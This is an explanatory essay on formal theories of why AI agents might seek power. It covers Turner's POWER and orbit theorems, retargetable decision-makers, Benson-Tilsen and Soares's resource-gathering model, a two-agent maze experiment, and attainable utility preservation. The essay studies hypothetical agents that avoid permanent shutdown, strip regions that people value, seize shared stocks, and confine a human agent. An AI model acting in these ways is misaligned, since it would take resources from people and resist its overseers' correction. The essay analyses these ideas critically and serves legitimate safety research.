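Empowerment is an existing measure of an agent's control over its surroundings that does not refer to goals. As Christoph Salge and colleagues defined it in 2014, it is the maximum possible mutual information between an agent's actions and what it observes n steps later. Mutual information is the amount, in bits, that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In a deterministic world with discrete states, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps,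 so an agent that can reach two states has 1 bit and an agent that can reach four has 2 bits.

The user has to choose the horizon n, and in the shop example this choice can determine whether earning the coin raises or lowers empowerment. With n = 1, an agent without the coin can reach two states and an agent with it can reach four, so earning the coin raises empowerment from 1 bit to 2. With n = 2, the agent without the coin can reach all five states, which gives about 2.3 bits, so earning the coin lowers empowerment. The effect on POWER also reverses, gradually, as γ rises, but γ, unlike n, is already part of the agent's description.

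Turner and colleagues gave counterexamples in which no choice of horizon helps. In one, empowerment depends on whether n is odd or even, so it never settles as n grows. The same would happen in the three-place world if the agent could not stay at either end. Starting from the centre, it could be at either end after an odd number of steps, so empowerment would be 1 bit, but it would always be back at the centre after an even number, so empowerment would be 0 bits. The centre's POWER under uniform rewards still settles at 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

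Another counterexample concerns choices at different times. In a simplified version, an agent walks down one of two corridors and then enters one of two rooms, where it remains. In the first building, the left corridor leads only to the left room and the right corridor only to the right room. In the second, either corridor leads to either room. From the start, the agent can reach two states at every horizon in both buildings, so empowerment is always 1 bit. Yet a goal that rewards both the left corridor and the right room is fully achievable only in the second building, because the two choices are independent there. With uniform rewards and γ = 0.5, POWER is about 0.62 in the first building and 0.67 in the second.

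These examples show that counting the states an agent can reach at a single moment misses something about control. They are weaker evidence against empowerment in general, because one could instead measure the information between an agent's actions and its whole path. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this option but preferred POWER for MDPs because it is built from optimal value. Empowerment avoids the problem of weighting goals. Turner conjectured, but did not prove, that in deterministic worlds with a state the agent can never leave, an agent's empowerment sets a minimum for its POWER.

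### Limited agents and estimates

POWER can be misleading because it is based on optimal values, which assume that the agent follows the best policy for each goal. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that a person buying a ticket therefore has the power to win. Turner and colleagues proposed a variant of POWER that instead uses the policy the agent would actually follow for each goal.

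In one example, an agent chooses between a left branch with two final states and a right branch with three. Two of the final states on the right are each reachable by only one action out of an astronomical number. Under uniform rewards and γ = 1, POWER is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. A variant of POWER that accounts for what the agent knows gives 2/3 on the left and 1/2 on the right if the agent has not found the two rare actions, so going left is the power-seeking choice. At the starting point, the variant gives 1/2 for an agent that acts at random, 3/4 for one that knows everything except the rare actions, and 5/6 for one that knows them all. An agent can therefore gain power in this sense by learning, without moving.

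Exact calculation is difficult even for an ideal agent, because the best policy changes from one reward function to another. Turner showed that it works well to draw reward functions at random, solve the MDP for each and average the results. With rewards between 0 and 1, his bound implies that 738 draws are enough to estimate a state's POWER to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of states. The same number is enough for the scaled version of attainable utility distance. Turner's training method, attainable utility preservation, estimates this distance from a sample of goals. Each draw still requires an optimal solution, which takes longer to compute with more states and actions. In a large environment, a researcher has to use learned approximations of the optimal values.

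## Why would most goals still favour gaining resources?

Four of the shop's five goals favour earning the coin, but a different list of goals could give a different count. Turner and colleagues wanted a definition of "most goals" that nobody could manipulate by choosing the list. They were also responding to a dispute between researchers who expected highly intelligent machines to seek power and others who thought this fear came from imagining machines as people. Their theorems derive the tendency to seek power from the layout of the environment and assume nothing about the agent except that it acts optimally.

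### Counting goals by moving their rewards around

The theory starts from optimality probability, which is the probability that an action is optimal when the reward function is drawn at random from a distribution. This probability depends on the distribution used. For example, if the only goal in the distribution is to stay broke, earning the coin has an optimality probability of 0.

To get round this, Turner and colleagues compare each goal with its own rearrangements. A permutation reassigns the same rewards among the states. A goal's orbit is the set of all goals that permutations can make from it. The shop's five goals form one orbit, because each gives a reward of 1 in one state and 0 in the other four. A goal that gives rewards of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the five states has an orbit of 120 goals.

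Most reward functions favour action X over action Y, in the paper's sense, if every orbit satisfies this condition:

number of goals for which X beats Y ≥ number of goals for which Y beats X

The count ignores ties. The condition has to hold in every orbit, so starting from a peculiar goal cannot refute it. The condition is weaker than the word "most" suggests, because an even split satisfies it. The same definition applies to distributions of goals, whose rewards can be rearranged in the same way.

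In the shop, swapping two rewards proves that most goals favour earning. If staying broke is strictly best for some goal, that goal must give a higher reward for being broke than for holding the coin. Otherwise, the agent could earn the coin and hold it forever without losing anything. Swapping those two rewards gives a goal for which earning is strictly best, because holding the coin now has a higher reward than being broke. Every goal that favours staying broke therefore has a partner in its orbit that favours earning, and no two of these goals share a partner.

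This argument guarantees only an even split, and an impatient agent can come close to one. For the 120 goals that pay 0 to 4, the counts are:

| γ | Goals that favour earning | Goals that favour staying broke |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.4 | 72 | 48 |
| 0.6 | 84 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 96 | 24 |

With γ = 0.1, the agent's choice depends almost entirely on whether the coin or being broke has the higher reward. With γ = 0.9, it stays broke only if being broke has the highest reward of all.

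### Branches that contain a copy of another branch

The general result uses the same kind of swap. For example, an agent might reach a fork where the left road runs through a wood to one cottage and the right road runs through a field to two. The agent stays for good in whichever cottage it enters. If we swap the wood with the field, and the left cottage with the nearer one on the right, the left-hand future becomes one of the right-hand futures, step for step, so the right branch contains a copy of the left one.

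The proof has four steps:

1. Take any goal for which going left is strictly best.
2. Swap its rewards in the way just described. The route to the nearer right-hand cottage is now worth what the left-hand route was worth, and the left-hand route is worth what that right-hand route was worth.
3. Going right is now strictly best.
4. Repeating the swap restores the original goal, so different goals that favour left always produce different goals that favour right.

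At least as many goals in each orbit therefore favour going right as going left. This holds at every discount rate, provided the agent can reach each branch only by choosing it at the fork. Turner and colleagues use a similar argument to show that going right also leads to at least as much POWER under most distributions of goals.

The copy has to be exact, including its timing. Turner's informal account of the theory, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, describes an agent that can eat candy now, or wait one step and then choose between a chocolate bar and hugging a friend. It keeps whatever it chooses forever. Waiting gives access to two final states and eating candy to only one, but the candy arrives a step sooner, so no swap of states turns the candy branch into part of the waiting branch.

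A one-step difference can change which option is best under most reward assignments. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 10, 9, 7 and 0 to candy, waiting, chocolate and hugging. With γ = 0.5, candy is best in 14 of them and waiting in 10, because a reward of 0 for the waiting step makes waiting much less valuable to an impatient agent. When γ is close to 1, waiting is best in 16 and candy in 8.

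### Very patient agents and shutdown

If an agent cares only about its average reward per step over an unlimited future, what happens before it reaches its final state or cycle doesn't matter. Each future can then be described by the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. Turner and colleagues proved that if one set of these long-run patterns contains a copy of another, at least as many goals in every orbit lead the agent to the larger set as to the smaller one. The proof requires that the patterns in the two sets share no states with any other pattern that could be best for some goal.

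This version needs much less symmetry, since the routes don't have to match. It applies to the waiting game, for example, where only an agent that waits can reach two of the three final states. It also implies that, when the agent could settle in several states, most goals do not lead it to settle in any particular one.

An agent may still pass through a state even though most goals give it no reason to stay there forever, as a robot may roll over a certain spot while crossing a room. Shutdown is different if the model represents it as a state the agent can never leave, because the agent can then avoid ending up shut down only by never entering that state. In Pac-Man, where a ghost's touch ends the game, an agent next to a ghost has one final state in one direction and thousands in others. Most reward functions on the game's states therefore favour staying alive, although few of them resemble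 the real scoring system.

The result for shutdown holds only if the shutdown is permanent. If the operators later switch the machine back on, a very patient agent can still reach its best final state, so it loses almost nothing by accepting the interruption.

The choice of options to compare also matters. Turner's informal account describes a position in noughts and crosses where one move keeps the game going and can lead to five final positions, while every other move ends the game. Among patient agents with random goals, the continuing move is best for 50% and each ending move is best for 10%. Continuing is therefore best five times as often as any single ending move, but only as often as all the ending moves combined.

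### Agreement about earning, disagreement about spending

Once the agent has the coin, it can keep the coin or buy A, B or C, and the best choice is whichever of these four states has the highest reward. Each choice is best for 30 of the 120 goals with rewards from 0 to 4. Among the 96 goals that favour earning the coin at γ = 0.9, each choice is best for 24.

As in the lottery model, the first move is much easier to predict than the second. An observer who knows only that the agent has one of these goals can be 80% confident that it will earn the coin, but must then guess among four equally likely second moves.

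The result about not settling in any particular state applies to holding the coin as well as to being broke. Three-quarters of the 120 goals favour spending it. By the same reasoning, we should expect most agents to acquire a resource but not to hoard it, at least when they can't get what they want while still holding it. If two agents had to share the coin, both could have good reason to want it, even if neither had any use for what the other would buy.

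### Being optimal, raising POWER and helping every goal

Most goals can favour an action that neither increases the agent's POWER nor leaves the agent better placed for every goal. Earning the coin in the shop is one such action. It is optimal for four of the five goals, yet it lowers POWER when γ = 0.9.

Turner and colleagues give an opposite example, in which an action leads to more POWER but is optimal for only a minority of goals. A small map reproduces their figures. In it, an agent at a crossroads can go to an inn or a junction. At the inn, it can stay for good or continue to the junction. From the junction, it can go to either of two towns, where it stays. Rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and γ approaches 1.

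From the inn, the agent can choose among three final places, so the inn's POWER is 3/4. From the junction, it can choose between two, so the junction's POWER is 2/3. But going to the inn is optimal only when the inn is the best of the three places, which is true for 1/3 of goals. For the other 2/3, one of the towns is best, and going through the inn is a detour.

The two measures give different results because POWER also depends on how much an agent with each goal gains or loses. An agent that wants a town loses only a little time at the inn, whereas an agent that wants the inn loses it forever by going to the junction.

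| Move and alternative | Goals for which the move is optimal | POWER after the move and after the alternative | Goals that the move sets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn the coin, or stay broke | 4 of 5 | 0.80 and 0.94 | Staying broke |
| Earn a coin that can be thrown away, or stay broke | 4 of 5 | 1.00 and 0.94 | Staying broke |
| Go to the inn, or to the junction | 1 in 3 | 0.75 and 0.67 | Reaching either town |

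The last column is never empty, because a choice between two different states always sets back some goal.

At some forks, the same action is optimal for most goals and leads to more POWER. If two actions lead a very patient agent to separate sets of final states, and one set contains a copy of the other, the action with the larger set has both properties. The inn doesn't meet this condition because an agent there can still reach both towns. Staying broke doesn't either, because a broke agent can still earn the coin later.

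### Agents that do not optimise

Real systems rarely find the best policy, so Turner and Prasad Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision procedure takes a setting, such as a list of utilities for the possible outcomes, and gives each outcome a probability. It is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if there is a permutation such that, whenever a setting makes the first set more likely than the second, the permuted setting makes the second more likely than the first.

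Their example is a simplified Pac-Man with three outcomes: dying to the ghost, eating a cherry and eating an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. The table shows how many of the six make a procedure more likely to choose one of the fruits than the ghost.

| Procedure | Fruit likelier | Equally likely | Ghost likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the outcome with the most utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
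| Choose the outcome with the least utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose with probability proportional to the exponential of utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Always choose the ghost | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Turner and Tadepalli proved the tendency for all of these except the last, which ignores its setting and so is not retargetable. They also proved it for choosing at random among equally good best outcomes, taking the best of several random draws, and drawing at random from the top fraction of outcomes. It holds even for an agent that does as badly as possible at its goal. In these cases the tendency favours survival because there are two fruits and one ghost, however the agent uses its utilities.

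The agent must be able to bring about the outcome it selects. Turner and Tadepalli contrast driving to a randomly chosen destination with turning the steering wheel at random. They make a similar point with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player explores a temple and collects items. DQN, an early learning algorithm, never picked up the first key, so no change to the rewards for items could have led it out of the first room. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores well enough that changing the rewards probably would change its behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable.

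The 2022 paper also gives a lower bound on the size of the majority. If n different permutations each turn a setting that favours set A into one that favours set B, and the results are all distinct, then at least n times as many settings in each orbit favour B as favour A. In the shop, a very patient agent's reward for being broke can be swapped with the reward for any of the four other states, which gives a majority of at least four to one. In a world where the agent can stay forever in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, at least three-quarters of every orbit favours avoiding shutdown. For Pac-Man, Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million favours dying immediately.

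### Where the theorems stop

Acquiring a resource usually takes work, which can break the symmetry. Suppose the agent must work for ten steps to earn the coin, and each step has a reward of 0 that stays fixed when the other rewards are permuted. With γ = 0.9, only 48 of the 120 goals that assign rewards of 0 to 4 now favour earning the coin, and 72 favour staying broke. With γ = 0.99, 96 again favour earning it and 24 favour staying broke.

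Patience does not help if trying to earn the coin could permanently ruin the agent. If the chance of ruin is 60%, and ruin brings a reward of 0, then 72 of the 120 goals favour staying broke even for an infinitely patient agent. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular chance events make the required similarity hard to satisfy. More ordinary features of the surroundings matter too. Driving to the nearest airport is a good first step towards most places on Earth, but not for someone with a private jet that can fly anywhere from home.

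The result also depends on whether rewards are attached to actions or to final outcomes. At the start of *Montezuma's Revenge* the player has five possible actions, and Turner and Tadepalli imagine that four of them are fatal. Most settings of the rewards lead a procedure to a fatal action if it chooses by rewards attached to actions, but to the one that keeps the player alive if it chooses by rewards attached to final outcomes.

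The count changes again if rewards depend on the agent's whole history, meaning the full sequence of states it passes through. Over ten moves in the shop, a broke agent has 146 possible histories. If each history has its own reward, each is best for an equal share of the orbit. Only 28 of the histories begin with earning the coin, so about 81% of these goals favour staying broke on the first move. Yet all but one of the 146 histories include earning the coin at some point, so nearly all of these goals still favour getting it, though at widely different times.

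The convergence disappears if the rewards depend on the exact list of buttons the agent presses. With four buttons at every step, each first press begins the same number of lists. The best list for a goal drawn from such an orbit is no more likely to earn the coin than random pressing. Few people would call such a list a goal, but the example shows that the theorems hold only for goals about states or outcomes.

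Most practical reward functions depend on a few features of a situation, such as which items an agent holds. Turner and Tadepalli considered an agent that maximises the reward of the screen it sees after 1,000 steps of *Montezuma's Revenge*. If every screen can have its own reward, the ratio of reward functions that favour leaving the first room to those that favour staying is very large. It is at least the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down. If the reward depends only on how many keys, swords, torches and amulets the agent holds, the guaranteed ratio is three to one. The agent's options are the same in both cases, so much of the difference comes from reward functions that would look like random noise to a person.

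An orbit also gives equal weight to all its members, but designers do not choose goals that way. Turner and colleagues note that people usually try to specify a good reward function, though it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. An 80% majority in an orbit therefore does not mean that a particular system has an 80% chance of seeking power.

The theorems concern sets of possible futures, not money, matter or energy, so they support the case for gaining a resource only where it opens up a larger set. Turner and colleagues conjecture the stronger claim that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

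Turner later became much more critical of how people used this work. In a note he added to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* in May 2023, he stood by its narrow technical claims but called it "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that the paper gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. Rewards change how a system behaves during training, but the system does not necessarily end up with the reward function as its goal.

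## How much does an agent gather before it spends, and from whom?

To illustrate his comparison with the consumer, Turner drew a small world in which an agent gains POWER and then spends it. One policy in that world makes the most POWER-seeking move in the first state and the least POWER-seeking move in the next, whatever the discount rate. It would be misleading to describe the whole policy as either power-seeking or not. Many pairs of policies can't be ranked by how much POWER they seek, because each seeks more than the other in some states.

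Turner also proved that some policy makes the most POWER-seeking move in every state. An agent that followed such a policy in the shop would never spend its coin, which suits only the goal of holding the coin. An agent with the goal of owning A, B or C gathers first and then spends. In the shop it gathers for only one step because there is only one coin to earn. Where an agent can keep gathering, how long it does so determines how much it takes, which matters to anyone else who needs the same resource.

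### When does it pay to stop gathering?

Suppose an agent owns a stock of some resource that grows by 10% at each step. The agent can spend the whole stock once, at a time of its own choosing, and the reward depends on how large the stock is by then. With γ = 0.95 and a starting stock of 1, waiting for t steps is worth

0.95ᵗ × u(1.1ᵗ)

where u is the utility the agent gets from spending a stock of a given size. If utility is proportional to the stock, each step of waiting multiplies the value by 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045, so it never pays to stop. If utility is the square root of the stock, so that four times as much is only twice as good, the factor is 0.95 × √1.1, or about 0.996, and the agent spends at once.

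Both agents prefer more of the resource to less, and they have the same patience and the same opportunities. These facts alone are not enough to predict whether either agent would gather forever or not at all.

The agent with proportional utility has no best plan. Whatever date it plans to spend on, it would do better to spend one step later, but if it waits forever it gets nothing. This happens because the stock here can grow without limit, which no real stock can do. It cannot happen in the finite MDPs that Turner's theorems cover.

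In a more realistic version, the growth rate falls linearly from 10% when the stock is tiny to zero at some maximum size. The agent should then wait until the next step's growth no longer makes up for the delay, and spend at that point. The table shows what fraction of its maximum size the stock has reached by then, for an agent that starts with very little.

| γ | Utility proportional to the stock | Utility equal to its square root |
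|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 47% of the maximum | Spends at once |
| 0.99 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 98% |

How much an agent gathers depends on the shape of its goal, its patience and the returns to further gathering. The shape of the goal strongly affects how much an impatient agent gathers, but a patient agent fills its store nearly to capacity whatever the shape.

The agent's behaviour also depends on the rule that it must spend everything at once. Suppose growth is again a steady 10% and γ = 0.95, but the square-root agent can spend a little at each step, with each step's reward equal to the square root of what it spends then. Its best plan is to spend a share of 1 − 0.95² × 1.1, or about 0.7% of the stock, at each step and let the rest grow, so the stock still increases by about 9% a step. This plan is worth 11.7, against 1 for spending everything immediately. Diminishing returns made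 the agent spend immediately when it had only one chance, but here they lead it to spread its spending over time and keep a growing stock indefinitely.

### Goals that can be fully met

Some goals require only a limited amount of resources. If the agent starts with a stock of 1, needs 2, and has no use for more, it waits eight steps for the stock to grow past 2 and then spends it. Waiting a ninth step would reduce the value by 5% with no benefit.

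This gives the agent a stopping point only if a stock of 2 guarantees success. Suppose instead that each unit of stock halves the probability of failure. A stock of 1 then succeeds half the time, and a stock of 2 three-quarters of the time. With γ = 0.95, the best plan is to wait five steps, which gives a 67% chance of success. With γ = 0.99, the best plan is to wait 17 steps, by which time the stock is about five times its original size and the chance of success is 97%. As γ approaches 1, the best waiting time grows without limit, because no stock makes success certain and delay barely reduces the value of success.

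Turner repeats an old example of this from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. Minsky imagined a machine that turns the whole Earth into computing equipment to maximize its chance of proving a mathematical conjecture. A single proof would meet the goal completely, but the machine keeps gathering because more computers make a proof slightly more likely. It can do so only if it puts very little weight on finishing soon, whereas a mathematician with a deadline would stop much earlier.

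### Taking from a region the agent doesn't care about

Unlike a stock that grows by itself, most resources have to be taken from somewhere. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) modelled an agent that can collect resources from places whose condition doesn't matter to it. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies risks from advanced AI. They wanted to express Omohundro's argument mathematically and to test the hope that a powerful machine with unrelated goals would leave people alone.

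Their model divides the universe into regions, each of which is in some state. At every step:

1. The agent allocates its resources among the regions, and may leave some unallocated.
2. In each region it chooses an action that the resources there make possible. One action, HALT, needs no resources.
3. Each region changes state and returns a set of resources to the agent, which may be larger or smaller than the set it received. These join whatever the agent left unallocated.

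The agent finishes by halting in every region at once. Its utility is the sum of the values it assigns to each region's final state, and it follows whichever strategy makes this sum largest. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use "resource" for matter and energy, but also for a technology that lets the agent turn some resources into others, or for whatever the agent needs before it can travel to a distant region.

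An agent is indifferent to a region if it values all the region's final states equally. Anything it does there can only be a means to something elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a series of actions in a region a "cheap lunch" if the agent gets back everything it puts in, plus something new. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to build and later return it. Strictly, their definition requires each action to return its inputs by the next step, so the panels qualify only if a step is long enough for them to return that energy.

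Their main theorem states when every optimal strategy takes new resources from a region to which the agent is indifferent. Three conditions are enough:

- There is a cheap lunch in the region.
- The agent can pay for it with resources that its plans elsewhere leave idle.
- The new resources let the agent do better elsewhere than it possibly could without them.

A small example shows how this works. An agent wants as many lamps as possible burning in a workshop with ten lamps. Each lamp takes one unit of fuel, and the agent has three units. A nearby meadow, to which the agent is indifferent, contains five more. To collect them, the agent has to put two units into a machine, which returns them afterwards. If it leaves the meadow alone it can light three lamps, and if it collects the fuel first it can light eight, so every optimal strategy involves the meadow. Changing one feature of the example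 at a time removes the reason to go there:

| Change to the example | Value of leaving the meadow alone | Value of taking the fuel |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3 | 8 |
| The workshop has only three lamps | 3 | 3 |
| The machine uses up its two units and finds only one | 3 | 2 |
| An untouched meadow is worth six lamps to the agent | 9 | 8 |
| Collecting takes 20 steps, and the final count loses 5% of its value per step | 3 | 2.9 |

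With only three lamps to light, the agent has fully met its goal and gains nothing from the meadow. It also loses nothing by taking the meadow's fuel, so the meadow isn't safe. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved a separate result for such cases. If a "cheap lunch" is available that uses only idle resources, at least one optimal strategy includes it. They have a similar worry about agents that accept any plan that is good enough, an idea they trace to Herbert Simon. Such an agent need not gather as much as possible, but one easy way to meet its standard would be to build a second, more ambitious agent.

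The row with a valued meadow illustrates a third theorem. An agent that cares about a region still takes from it whenever the gain elsewhere is larger than the difference in value between the region's best and worst possible states. Here the gain is five lamps, so the agent leaves alone a meadow worth six lamps but would take from one worth four.

The last row isn't part of the published model. Benson-Tilsen and Soares count only the final state, however many steps it takes, so their agent has no reason to hurry. It therefore resembles the very patient agents in the stopping problem, which gather nearly everything they can. An agent that discounts the future may leave a region alone just because collecting from it is slow.

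All three theorems also concern only whether an agent takes at least one action that yields new resources, and picking up a single branch would count. Benson-Tilsen and Soares get a much stronger result from a toy example they call the Bit Universe. Each region contains the same number of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or burnt. The agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, which ruins the bit permanently, or use a unit of energy to switch a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, though 1s in some regions may count for more than 1s in others.

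If the agent places no value on a region, it burns all of that region's bits, or all but one, provided that the other regions start with at least as many 0s as that region has bits. If the agent does value the region, it still sets some bits to 1 and burns others until at most one 0 remains there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare this region to the one where humans live. An agent that values the human region by some measure will rearrange it to score well on that measure, and people are unlikely to want the result. The comparison is fair for goals that resemble counting 1s. It leaves out goals that favour keeping a region as it is, such as the goal of the agent that prized an untouched meadow, because no goal in the Bit Universe has that form.

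### Abundance and trade

The physicist Frank Tipler argued that space has so many resources that powerful machines would have no reason to compete with people for those on Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent that can mine the asteroids can also strip the Earth, and will do both unless stripping the Earth would use more resources than it yields. They estimate that a square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter there holds about a hundred million joules of chemical energy, equal to about ten days of sunlight.

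Their reply depends on the agent having spare resources. In the model, the agent can act in every region at once, so working in one place never delays work in another unless both need the same resources. If the agent had only a limited number of machines, and each gained more in the asteroid belt, sending one to Earth would mean giving up a larger gain. Earth would then be safe for as long as machines were scarce. An agent that could use its profits to build more machines would eventually have enough for both.

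J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser had offered a different reason for optimism, that cooperation and trade are useful for most goals too. In the model, people living in the meadow might offer an agent that has three units of fuel four more for a service that uses none of its fuel. If seizing all five units in the meadow would mean losing two in a fight, the agent ends up with seven units by trading and six by fighting, so it trades. An agent strong enough to win without loss would end up with eight by fighting, so it would seize the fuel instead. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that trade protects people only while the agent is not much more powerful than all of them together.

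That conclusion follows from demanding assumptions. The agent always finds the best strategy and knows in advance what each action will do. It stands outside the world it acts on, so the model can represent its destruction only crudely. Other agents appear only as features of a region, and the agent can predict how the region will respond. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objects that such specific rules for regions and resources limit how much the results can support a claim about a wide range of situations. David Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* uses the model as one of its two main examples of theorems that face general difficulties.

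### Two agents in a maze

To study competition directly, a researcher needs a measure of power for more than one agent. In *Instrumental convergence* (2022), Edouard Harris and a co-author with the username simonsdsuo adapted Turner's POWER and computed it for two agents in a maze of 31 cells on a seven-by-seven grid. Agent H represents a human and agent A represents a powerful AI. A state is a pair of positions, one for each agent, so there are 961 states when both agents may stand in the same cell.

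The procedure reflects an assumption that AI systems learn far faster than people:

1. Draw a reward function for each agent, with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Train H to do as well as possible while A is still moving at random.
3. Freeze H's policy and train A to do as well as possible against it.
4. Repeat this for many pairs of reward functions, and average how well each agent does from each state.

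H cannot adapt to A. Its POWER therefore measures how well its existing policy serves it once A has arrived, whereas A's POWER is based on the best response to that policy.

Harris and his co-author controlled how similar the two agents' goals were by drawing their reward functions as a pair. The correlation between the agents' rewards was 1 when both always received the same function and 0 when the functions were drawn independently. The maze experiments used only independently drawn functions. For each setting, the researchers computed the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all states. A negative correlation means that one agent tends to have high POWER in states where the other has low POWER.

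| γ | Agents may share a cell | Agents may not share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The correlation is negative in every case, although the two agents' goals were unrelated. Harris and simonsdsuo call this instrumental misalignment by default. In one comparison with γ = 0.1, H stays in the same corridor cell. Its POWER is 0.680 when A is in a corridor and 0.653 when A is at a junction, where A has more places to go next.

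A's options matter to H, even though the two can walk through each other, because each reward function assigns a number to every pair of positions. An agent with a typical goal therefore cares where the other one is standing. If each agent had cared only about its own position, A could not have affected H's results at all. The goals are statistically unrelated, but they all concern where both agents are.

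The conflict was also one-sided in these experiments. H did worse when A stood somewhere with many options, but A's POWER hardly depended on where H was. The order of training probably explains much of this, since A had learned to exploit a partner that could not respond.

When the agents could not share a cell, they could block each other, and the effect depended on how patient they were. The short-sighted agents both had less POWER when they stood next to each other, which gave them a common interest in keeping apart and made the correlation less negative. In the comparison above, A now blocks H's path when it stands next to H in the corridor. H's POWER in that state falls to 0.640, which is now lower than the 0.651 it has with A at the junction.

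The far-sighted agents became more opposed. One corridor in the maze is a dead end, and A had its highest POWER, and H low POWER, when H was inside and A was close enough to shut it in. A's rewards depend on where H is, so being able to hold H in place is useful for many of A's goals. Harris and his co-author report that signs of this tactic appeared rather suddenly somewhere above γ = 0.9 as they increased the discount rate, but they did not publish the data behind this.

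An earlier experiment on a three-by-three grid had also produced a negative POWER correlation, about −0.5, when the agents' goals were unrelated. The researchers also tested partly similar goals by giving both agents the same rewards with some probability and unrelated rewards otherwise. The POWER correlation reached zero only when the correlation between the goals was about 0.2. When the goals were identical, the POWER correlation was 1, and H benefited from A having more options because A would use them for their shared purpose. The 0.2 figure depends on this way of mixing goals, so it is not a general estimate of how similar two agents' goals must be for the negative correlation to disappear.

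These experiments are evidence that agents can come to value positions at each other's expense without having opposed goals. They are weaker evidence about resources, because nothing in the maze runs out and neither agent can store or use up anything. The correlations also weight every state equally, including states the agents would seldom reach. And random rewards over pairs of positions make every goal depend on both agents, which is true of only some human goals.

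### When one agent's power costs another nothing

Two agents can both have a great deal of power over the same thing. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but if any one of them suggested something else, the others would defer. Each friend could therefore get any pizza by asking for it. Tarsney uses "power" to mean the ability to influence outcomes, so each friend has absolute power over the order, and nobody has it at anyone else's expense.

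The case works because an agent's power is what it could bring about, given how others would actually respond. Two friends who insisted on different toppings could not both get their way. Tarsney thinks it plausible that power becomes at least partly rivalrous once agents want different things and will not defer to each other, since one can secure an outcome only if the other cannot prevent it. An agent that sought power in those conditions would, to some extent, be trying to take it from others. He leaves open exactly when this happens.

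Friends choosing a pizza can share control over the toppings without any loss, but a slice that one of them eats is gone for the rest. If they agree about goals, they have no conflict over the toppings, but they can still conflict over the slices if they care who gets them. Matter and energy are like the slices. Several agents with the same selfish goal, such as each owning as much as possible, would be in sharper conflict than agents whose goals had nothing in common.

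Rivalry can also shorten the time an agent gathers before it spends. In the stopping problem, the agent with proportional utility gained 4.5% in value by waiting another step. If there is a 5% chance at each step that someone else takes the stock, waiting multiplies the value by about 0.993 instead of 1.045, so the agent does best to spend at once. Rivalry can also give the agent a reason to spend part of the stock on guarding the rest or on removing the threat.

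The effect is stronger if two such agents share one stock. Suppose either can seize all of it at any step, and they get half each if both seize it at once. Both would benefit from waiting, because after 16 steps half the stock would be worth slightly more, even after discounting, than all of it is now. But whatever date they agree on, each would do better to seize everything one step earlier, which is worth about 96% of the final stock instead of half. Because each expects the other to do this, they divide the stock at the first step, even though each would have gathered indefinitely if left alone. They could avoid this if each could stop the other from seizing the stock early, or if both wanted it for the same purpose.

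## Can an agent be trained to leave its other options intact?

An agent that strips a meadow of fuel or seizes a shared stock does so because its reward function doesn't penalise it for what others lose. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a training method that adds a penalty for changing how well the agent could do at goals other than its task. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced it for designers who expect to get the reward function slightly wrong and correct it later, which is useless if the agent has already broken the equipment that the right goal needs.

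The method uses Q-values. For a given goal, Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following the best policy from then on. The designer supplies a task reward R, some auxiliary goals and a weight λ, and the agent then learns from this reward:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

The average is over the auxiliary goals. "Nothing" is an action that leaves things alone. The penalty is essentially an estimate of the attainable utility distance between acting and waiting.

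### A purchase with a penalty

Suppose an agent in the shop has γ = 0.9, holds the coin and has the task of buying good A. It can buy A with the right to return it for the coin, which earns a task reward of 0.9, or get a slightly better deal with no refund, which earns 1. Later purchases earn nothing. The three auxiliary goals are to own A, to own B and to own C.

| | Keep the coin | Buy A with a refund | Buy A with no refund |
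|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value for owning A | 8.1 | 9 | 9 |
| Q-value for owning B | 8.1 | 7.3 | 0 |
| Q-value for owning C | 8.1 | 7.3 | 0 |
| Average change from keeping the coin | 0 | 0.84 | 5.7 |
| Task reward | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Task reward minus penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.43 |

Without the penalty, the agent chooses the better deal and permanently gives up B and C. With a penalty weight of 0.1, or any weight between about 0.02 and 1.07, it chooses the purchase it can reverse. Above that range, it keeps the coin and never does its task.

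### Moves that are easy to undo

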